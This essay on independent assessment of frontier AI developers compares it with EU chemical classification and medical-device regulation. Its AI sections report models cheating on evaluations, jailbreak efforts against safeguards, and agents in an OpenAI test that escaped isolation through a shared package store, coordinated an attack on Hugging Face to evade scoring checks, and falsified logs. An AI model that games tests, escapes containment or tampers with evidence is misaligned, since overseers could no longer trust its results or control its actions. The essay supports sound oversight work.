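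ARC Prize has good reason to keep the plainer set-up, which lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. A safety assessor should care more about the higher score, because an attacker would use whatever features the company sells. The games are harmless, but if a developer had to strengthen its safeguards when a model scored 80% on a test of dangerous abilities, then with a gap this large, the choice of set-up could decide the safety level.

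METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how METR scored cheating. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the number of hours a person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

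| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may penalize a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

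METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for accelerating AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's independent judgement relied partly on evidence from the developer.

Cheating is common in other tests too. The Decoder reports that AISI's figures for cheating by five models in cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat, and it found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat. Testers can fix the flaws in a test that allow cheating, but they then have to retest older models to compare them fairly with newer ones.

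Test results also depend on how much time and computing power testers have. AISI found that raising the cap on computing power changed both how capable models appeared and how fast they seemed to be improving. Outside testers may have little time for elaborate tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

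A developer that says its model lacks an ability should explain how hard its testers tried to elicit it, and should leave a margin for what they missed. The margin must also allow for later improvements in tools, because a model that narrowly fails a test today could pass it next year with better tools, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### What 300 failed attacks would show

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and never get through. If every attack has the same chance *p* of success and the attacks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to believe after *n* failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the largest value that remains believable is roughly

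*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, which for 300 failures is about 1%.

An attacker can try repeatedly, so a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million, testers would need to see about three million failures in a row.

Real attackers also don't fit the rule's assumptions. They learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt is more likely to work than their first. The testers' 300 attacks may have been variations on a few ideas, in which case they show little about how the safeguards would handle a new idea. A single success may also matter far more than you would expect from the success rate. Testers worry most about a "universal jailbreak", a way round a model's safety rules that works for many different requests. If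 someone publishes one, people who could never have found it themselves can use it.

The rule is more useful for a fixed set of requests, where attackers don't adapt to refusals. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who got past the refusals by trying repeatedly would still face OpenAI's other protections, such as monitoring of risky accounts.

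AISI often measures how long its own experts need to break a model's safeguards, which makes more sense than a success rate when attackers learn as they go. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's red team, the staff who play the attackers, found a way round the safeguards of every frontier system they tested. They needed five hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

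Safeguards have therefore improved a great deal but are still not secure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in another test, the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Davies also found that more capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. He attributes the improvement in safeguards to the developers' engineering work.

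It is hard to estimate from these times how long a criminal would need. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguard systems, model versions with some guardrails removed and internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, and OpenAI switched off some protections so they could test the others. An outsider without this help would probably need longer, but outsiders are more numerous and can keep trying for months. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be a poor measure of security.

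Safeguards can also be measured by how much it costs to break them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken in the tests, though a larger or cleverer attack might still succeed. The two failures are more conclusive, and the companies responsible can hardly attribute them to the test, because all four models faced identical conditions. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so a company would struggle to argue that it was impossible to meet.

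Assessors also need to test each layer of protection separately, because a strong layer can hide weaknesses in another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant of the model, without the outer filters that block biological requests, rarely refused to help with evading biological screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused all such requests, so a test of the complete system would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and the public release was on 17 November, so outside testing can lead to a repair even on a tight schedule.

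### The isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face

A developer also makes claims about its own practices, including how it contains models during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI began a cyber test with tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how that isolation failed.

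Faults in the test gave some agents impossible tasks, and those agents looked for ways to cheat. All the agents got software packages from the same internal store, where users could see each other's activity. One agent used the store to set up a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

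The agents seem to have attacked an outside company mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they were trying to get round that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built one.

An assessor who read only the test plan might well have accepted that the agents were isolated, since each had its own enclosed workspace. A better check would have been to list every service the agents shared and test whether one agent could leave something there for another to find. In principle, this is about as simple as checking which way air moves at a laboratory door. But the assessor would have had to check every shared service, because the agents had already started another message board five hours earlier and also passed files through outside services.

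The investigation shows what outsiders can learn after such a failure. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread or whether the planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents got together, but not whether running a similar test again would be safe.

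They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, working from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning that the company had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set. In total, they spent six days there, had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. The extra time improved their understanding considerably. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE", a common term on the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

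Wijk and colleagues also checked whether the records were complete. They took 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity there. Any assessor who depends on a company for data could use the same method if one set of records can be checked against another.

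The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though other copies had taken part in the incident. They caught several errors in Sol's analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the commands an agent had run, apparently as small experiments. Agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the board until the next day. The investigators think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out. Biosafety inspectors, by contrast, can read a laboratory's logbook themselves,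 and a virus cannot alter it.

METR thinks a full investigation should also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address the cause. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A developer that releases a new model every few months would have to wait for the findings or go ahead without them.

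Professional assessors have lost control of agents too. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If every run had carried that average risk, a trial of ten runs would have had a 43% chance of showing no such action. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened its internet access controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, before resuming most of its work around the start of October. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee their agents would stay inside test environments.

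### Compared with testing a filter

A technician who tests a laboratory's exhaust filter can use the same pass mark every year because the particles it must stop do not change. AI tests become outdated much faster. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. Pass marks for safeguards will also have to change. Resisting human experts for seven hours was a good result in 2025, but it may be inadequate once attackers can automate their search.

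If AI assessors agree on the tasks, tools and scoring rules, their results can be almost as repeatable as those of a filter test. They also have an advantage over laboratory inspectors, because a developer can give several teams identical copies of a model, while a university cannot copy its BSL-3 suite. Most of the uncertainty in METR's and ARC Prize's results came from the testers' choices, many of which a common standard could settle in advance.

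However, a standard would not make the results apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results were informative about other settings. Filter tests have this problem much less, because a filter does the same job during the test as on any other day.

The largest difference is how long a pass remains valid. Laboratories normally recheck their BSL-3 systems once a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a correct conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and people find new ways to use them.

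A safeguard can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old faults had not returned. While developing GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks after its predecessor, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted which requests the model would refuse, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI caught the decline because it tested again, and an outside assessor's certificate for the earlier model would not have revealed it.

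Biosafety regulators partly account for changes after approval by requiring a select agent laboratory to amend its registration before it adds a room or an agent. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI. Assessors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. Assessors would return after a new release or a serious incident, and automated checks would monitor the parts of the system that change fastest. The developer would need to report changes promptly, but assessors could check its software records to confirm that it had.

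Records of this kind are the best evidence that AI can be inspected even though it changes often. An assessor can read server logs, find out who changed a safeguard and when, and interview staff, just as a biosafety inspector can read training records and interview technicians. The assessor doesn't need a theory of how a model works to discover that a filter was off for a weekend, or that a safety review took place after a release instead of before it. Software can also record such events automatically, while a laboratory often depends on somebody remembering to write them down.

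Even a good result can be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. But if a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to evade the monitors. METR says no ordinary test before release can settle whether it has, because assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

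Few outsiders currently inspect AI companies in depth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. For leading companies, they recommend the second level in the near term, where auditors see more non-public information and rely less on what the company says. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet.

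Even good records do not prove that a safeguard works. The Army's laboratory at Dugway could document its method for killing anthrax, but the method did not work. A log can likewise show that a filter was on all year without showing that it stopped anyone, so the assessor still has to attack the filter. The Hugging Face incident shows that the company also has to keep its logs where its models cannot change them, a requirement that biosafety inspectors have never needed. The assessor should test whether the models can change the logs.

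## Self-classification of chemicals and medical devices

AI developers have graded their own models only since 2023, so their record is too short to show how often they choose the wrong level. Chemical suppliers in the European Union have classified their own chemicals under a similar system since 2008, and a public register lists their classifications. Medical device makers in the EU also choose the risk class of their own products, though an outside body has to check their work on riskier ones.

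### Two ways to classify a chemical

The EU's rules on classification, labelling and packaging, known as CLP, divide chemical hazards into classes such as flammability, cancer and harm to aquatic life. Many classes are divided into categories by severity. The classification determines what the label must say, and a supplier can lose its market because of it. For example, consumer products may no longer contain a substance if the EU itself places it in one of the top two categories for causing cancer, genetic mutations or harm to reproduction.

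Most classification is self-classification. The company that makes, imports or uses a substance collects the available data, judges how reliable they are and compares them with the criteria. It then notifies the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which adds the result to a public inventory. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), nobody reviews or verifies these notifications.

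The other route produces a "harmonised" classification, which binds every supplier. Usually a national authority sends ECHA a proposal, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment gives an opinion, and the Commission decides whether to write the classification into law. If it does, suppliers may no longer judge for themselves the hazards it covers, but they must still classify the substance for all other hazards. One substance can therefore have a binding classification for cancer and the supplier's own classification for flammability.

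The EU mainly uses harmonised classification for the hazards it worries about most. These include cancer, mutations, reproductive harm and respiratory allergies. A 2024 revision added hormone disruption and several kinds of persistent environmental pollution. In December 2021, about 4,500 of the roughly 206,000 substances in the inventory (2%) had a harmonised classification. Companies had classified the rest themselves.

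### How often suppliers disagree

Several companies often sell the same substance, so the inventory shows whether they classify it the same way, which no AI system card can show. In 2021, 22% of substances had at least two classifications, only slightly below the roughly 25% that ECHA (2013) reported.

The 78% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Those substances averaged 1.4 notifications each and accounted for only 31% of the roughly 751,000 notifications. More than half of them must therefore have had just one notification, so no disagreement was possible. The other 22% of substances averaged almost 12 notifications each.

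Companies can also notify as a group, and these groups average 44 members. If every member is counted separately, there are more than 10 million notifications, and the Commission finds that 77% of them agree on a classification. This percentage is a fair measure of how many companies use the same label, but not of how many chose it independently, because one member may have done the work for the whole group.

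Some differences are legitimate. One supplier's product may contain a hazardous impurity that another's lacks, and a powder may be more dangerous than a solid block. Other differences arise because companies have different data, read the same study differently or never update an old entry. ECHA also found clear mistakes, such as a wrong hazard statement. The Commission does not say how much each cause contributes, so the 22% is not an error rate. In a 2017 survey, 59% of companies using the inventory had seen more than one classification for a substance. That figure is even further from an error rate, because many of those companies could have seen the same well-known substance.

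Disagreement between suppliers also doesn't show that they favour milder classifications. If two suppliers classify an identical product differently, at least one is wrong, but it may be the one with the more severe label. Researchers could test for bias by counting how often suppliers had chosen a milder classification for substances that later received a harmonised one. That count could overstate the bias, because authorities tend to pick substances they already suspect are under-classified.

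Agreement between companies' classifications can also mislead, because ECHA's submission tools suggest existing classifications to a company that notifies a substance already in the inventory. This saves work for a small importer without a toxicologist, but one early mistake can spread until it looks like a consensus.

### Why the companies did not settle it themselves

CLP requires companies that notify the same substance to "make every effort" to agree on an entry. In 2015 ECHA contacted about 3,985 companies that had notified 97 substances and invited them to discuss their differences on an online platform. Fewer than 5% used it. The number of notifications fell by nearly 1,000, but the number of different classifications did not fall, and ECHA closed the platform.

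The companies had little reason to take part. Nothing happened to those that failed to agree, and one that accepted a more severe classification might have had to change its labels while a competitor that did not respond kept its own. The public inventory did not name notifiers, so a company outside a group could not easily find out who disagreed with it. ECHA had no legal basis to correct even an obvious mistake.

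For these reasons, the pilot is better evidence of weak rules than of dishonesty. Companies that had deliberately chosen a low class would not have taken part, but neither would honest companies with other priorities.

### What the data checks found

A classification can be only as reliable as the data behind it. REACH, the EU's main law on chemical safety, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in quantity and to supply data on a list of properties, called endpoints, such as toxicity to fish. Companies must supply more data for larger volumes.

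*REACH Compliance*, published by Germany's federal environment ministry (BMUV), examines how well companies had done this for substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. Of the 1,814 dossiers that government reviewers could evaluate, 58% did not meet the information requirements. In most of these, the data were missing or inadequate for one or two endpoints. Often the company had tested a material that did not match the registered substance, or had not followed the proper test guidelines. The remaining 42% were not all judged compliant, because they include dossiers that the reviewers found too complex to decide.

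For substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, counted endpoints instead of whole dossiers. At least 24% of the entries they assessed broke the rules, and on average they could reach no decision on 31%. Because the two German figures measure different things, they don't show that companies did better with the smaller volumes. If eight endpoints each failed independently 24% of the time, 89% of dossiers would contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in the worst dossiers, which would make the share lower.

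ECHA's own checks have also found high failure rates. *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers* reports that 69% of the dossiers ECHA had evaluated by the end of 2013 were non-compliant. ECHA had chosen some of them at random and others because it already had concerns about them, so the figure is weak evidence about the average dossier. In 2024, ECHA carried out 313 checks, mainly on dossiers that might have gaps, and sent companies 208 decisions asking for more data, according to the National Law Review.

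Companies that register the same substance normally submit their data jointly, but some opt out. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026) says that ECHA assessed 13 dossiers from such companies and found almost all of them non-compliant. The companies may have opted out to avoid paying for studies, or because they lacked the larger group's expertise, but 13 dossiers are too few to tell which.

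None of these checks directly tested whether a substance was in the right class. They found missing and unsuitable data, which shows a failure to do the work but doesn't prove a motive. Still, these failures tend to push classification toward fewer warnings. If nobody has tested whether a substance harms reproduction, a supplier will usually have no basis for a warning about it, so the missing data looks like a clean result even if the company didn't mean to hide anything.

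Under CLP, a company that classifies a substance for some hazards but not others must tell ECHA whether it lacked data, had inconclusive data or had enough data to show that the criteria for the others were not met. But the Commission noted that in 2022 the public inventory left this information out. Customers therefore could not tell whether a substance had passed a test or had never been tested.

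### What the 2024 revision changed

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) addressed several of these weaknesses. A company must now give ECHA its reason if it chooses a classification milder than the most severe one in the inventory, or if it introduces a more severe one. The first requirement is more valuable because it makes the most severe classification the default without forcing every company to adopt it. The second may discourage a careful company from being the first to report a hazard, though a company with real evidence should be able to explain its reason in a few lines.

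Companies must also update a notification within six months of deciding to change a classification, and ECHA now publishes their names unless they can justify confidentiality. Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026) dates the first publication of names to July 2026, so it is too early to see an effect. There is some reason to doubt it will work, because ECHA offered companies in the 2015 pilot a place to talk and few of them took part. Publicity could still work through customers, since a large customer may now ask its supplier why a competitor puts a more serious warning on the same chemical.

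The revision gave ECHA less power than its preamble suggests. The preamble says the agency should be able to "require" a company to correct a wrong entry, but the article says only that ECHA shall "request" the correct one. ECHA cannot write the new classification itself. That can be done only through the harmonised route, where the revision made larger changes. The Commission can now ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal, whereas it previously had to wait for somebody else to do so, and a proposal can cover a group of similar substances.

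ECHA redesigned the inventory in May 2025 to help users find the classification with the most agreement, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Available in ECHA CHEM* (2025). But under the revised law, companies must justify departing from the most severe classification, which may be a minority view. For a user who wants to avoid harm, the most severe classification is the more useful comparison, at least until someone has checked whether the majority worked independently.

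### Medical devices in the EU and the United States

Device makers face more outside checks than chemical suppliers, but the EU and the United States put them in different places.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the class | The manufacturer, from written rules | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for each type of device |
| Low-risk devices | The manufacturer declares that most of them comply | Most need no FDA review before sale |
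| Higher-risk devices | A notified body checks them | The FDA reviews a claim of equivalence or, for the riskiest, the device's own evidence |
| Who settles a dispute over the class | A national authority | The FDA |

The EU's written rules classify a medical device by facts such as whether it enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it delivers a medicine. If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. Two people who agree about what a device does should usually assign it the same class, but no one could promise that consistency for most AI developers' capability thresholds.

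The manufacturer nonetheless decides the device's intended purpose, which is an important factor in its classification. An app sold for general fitness is not a medical device, but much the same app sold to help doctors diagnose heart disease is one, and a notified body must assess it. A company can therefore keep its product out of a higher class by stating a more limited purpose, and this complies with the rules even if doctors use the app for diagnosis anyway.

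A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that a national authority has designated to check devices. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. If they disagree about a device's class, the authority in the manufacturer's country decides, so the notified body does not have to persuade its own customer. But if they agree on a class that is too low, no one is likely to refer the case to the authority.

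American manufacturers have less room to choose, because the FDA sets the class for each type of device in its regulations. Manufacturers then bring many devices to market by claiming that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which may itself have entered the same way. If each generation were 5% higher than the last on some measure, the tenth would be 63% higher than the original. Anthropic avoided this kind of drift in its newer weapons threshold by comparing every model with the AI of 2023.

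A count of recalls would not be enough on its own to judge the equivalence route. Equivalent devices could account for most recalls simply because they account for most devices. A recall may also follow from a manufacturing fault, which a higher class would not necessarily have prevented.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body was in auditing, not classification. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) for years without discovering that it filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The EU had already put breast implants in its highest class, and PIP had the outside certification required for that class.

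French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. PIP's staff had known when the certifier's auditors were coming and had hidden the evidence. A French court later convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud.

PIP paid its certifier, and the case is consistent with the common view that paid certifiers go easy on their clients, but does not prove it. A government-paid auditor who announced his visits and read the same false records would also have missed the fraud. The rules were a more certain problem. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. It had to act only once there was evidence that something might be wrong, and PIP had carefully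 hidden such evidence from the auditors.

The PIP case is therefore evidence of fraud by the manufacturer and of unclear or inadequate duties for the certifier, but we can learn little from it about how often honest manufacturers choose too low a class. It also shows the value of user reports, since the reported ruptures gave the authorities a reason to investigate and the paperwork had not.

### How far this carries to AI

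Precise rules help most when people agree on the facts. CLP sorts substances that are poisonous in a single dose into four categories by numerical limits, often based on the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. A toxicologist can apply these limits in minutes, but two companies with different studies may still choose different categories. AI developers could write equally precise thresholds and disagree even more, because their tests are much newer. Even with established test guidelines to check chemical dossiers against, the German reviewers could not reach a decision on nearly a third of the endpoints for medium-volume substances.

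A public register would reveal less about AI than it does about chemicals. Dozens of companies may sell the same solvent, but usually only one developer classifies a frontier model, so there is no second entry to compare with the first. Models with openly published weights are an exception, since anyone with the skill and computing power can test an identical copy. For closed models, the nearest equivalent would be to give several developers the same test results and ask each to assign a level. Disagreement would show differences between their thresholds, but not which developer was right.

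Binding classification is the only one of these remedies that is certain to remove disagreement, because every supplier must use the authority's classification, even when it is wrong. The EU has set binding classifications for only about one substance in fifty, but there are so few frontier models that an authority could plausibly classify all of them.

The chemicals system would be difficult to apply to AI because it is slow. The Commission should preferably adopt a harmonised classification by the end of the calendar year after the committee's opinion, and suppliers then usually have another 18 months before it applies. On that schedule, a classification based on an opinion published in January 2026 might not apply until the middle of 2029. The chemical will not have changed by then, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version in about eleven weeks. An authority for AI would have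 to give a provisional answer within days and correct it later, which no part of the chemicals system was designed to do.

AI developers could adopt one part of CLP without involving any authority. Whenever a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, it could state whether it did not test for the ability, its tests were inconclusive, or its tests were good enough to show that the model lacked the ability. Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5 had not reached the higher weapons threshold would have fallen into the inconclusive category, because the evidence was mixed.

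## Outside checks on AI developers in late 2026

In late 2026, no authority gave AI models a binding classification of the kind the European Union gives some chemicals. Outsiders can still check whether a developer has a safety framework, whether it follows the framework, whether the framework is strict enough, and whether a particular model is at the right level. American law dealt mainly with the first two questions. Outsiders who examined a model's level could offer only an opinion.

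### What each check examines

The table covers the main checks in the United States and Britain.

| Check | What it examines | Legal force | Access | What becomes public | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a framework exists and the developer follows it | Binding on large developers | Published documents, confidential summaries and incident reports | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |
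| California's SB 813 | Whether a developer's controls meet state law | Developers need not take part | Whatever the developer and auditor agree | The auditor's methods, but not necessarily its findings | The auditor can lose its state designation |
| Tests by the UK and US government institutes | A model's abilities and safeguards | Voluntary | Agreed with the developer, sometimes including versions without safeguards | Some results | None |
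| White House accord | Safety practices | Voluntary | Left open | Left open | None |
| Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI | Particular safeguards and how models behave | Agreement with the company | Agreed with the company | Some findings, which OpenAI can redact | None |
| METR's reviews | Whether the evidence supports a level | Voluntary | What the developer shares | METR's opinion | None |

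None of these checks covers whether a whole framework is strict enough, though some of them test individual safeguards.

METR's reviews come closest to checking a safety level. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights, could reach the High threshold if someone retrained it for harm. The review covered biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, but not OpenAI's third category. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

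The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls this kind of work confirmatory because the assessor checks whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions. Other assessors use independent methods. A confirmatory review can establish that a developer drew a fair conclusion from its results, but independent testing is more likely to find an ability that the developer's tests missed.

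METR went further with GPT-5.6 Sol and ran its own tests, but OpenAI could have kept its own classification even if METR had disagreed.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has some power to delay releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that doubts the company's oversight is independent enough, quotes court testimony that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that the company had not pushed back. This is evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives send it, but the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

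The European Commission has broader powers than any American regulator. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission would judge the model's risk rather than whether the company had assigned it the right safety level, but a company would gain little from assigning a low level if it then had to withdraw the model.

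### California's three laws

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. They must also summarize, in the report on each new model, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by stating that it did all the testing itself.

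The law also gives a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. The developer could apparently raise a threshold, release a model under the new definition and only then explain the change. Anthropic revised its CB-2 weapons threshold two weeks before it announced Mythos 5, a gap shorter than the 30 days the law allows.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 does not give the office power to change a model's safety level. From 2027, another department must advise the legislature each year on which models and companies the law should cover, but its review does not include the companies'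 thresholds.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that one, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The other, SB 813, sets up a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving them. An approved organization reports to the agency and the legislature no sooner than a year after its approval, so the first reports may not arrive until 2029.

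No developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit. The main legal incentive for an audit is that a court can consider it if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI, though the audit does not settle the case. The law defines the audits it covers as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed a weak framework without having to criticize it.

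According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have created a commission to publish "advanced safety standards" for systems well above the legal minimum. Those standards would have been the closest the state came to testing whether a framework was strict enough, but the signed law contains neither the commission nor the standards.

The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including the engineers is sensible because few other people know how these systems work, and competitors have some reason to object to a standard that suits only one of them. But the companies also share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet.

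New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Mandatory audits would go beyond anything in California's laws, but their value will depend on whether auditors can question a developer's thresholds or only check its compliance with them.

### Government testers and the White House accord

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes these agreements as voluntary. Both bodies have government staff and strong technical skills, but neither can stop a release. OpenAI treats independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests under its own framework.

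Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames this on AI companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CNBC (2026). The accord left open who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to, so a company could probably keep its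 promise by inviting one evaluator to examine one safeguard.

The accord may still have had some effect. OpenAI cited it when it announced four agreements with outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised outside assessors in September, more than two weeks before the signing, so the company might have made the agreements anyway.

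### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to bring in such assessors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. NPR reports that they will have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilot projects that the nonprofits would fund.

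OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards. The two organizations have not verified the repairs, whereas a biosafety laboratory would normally have to retest a filter that had failed.

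On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | Subject | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Two reports, after OpenAI has had the chance to request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
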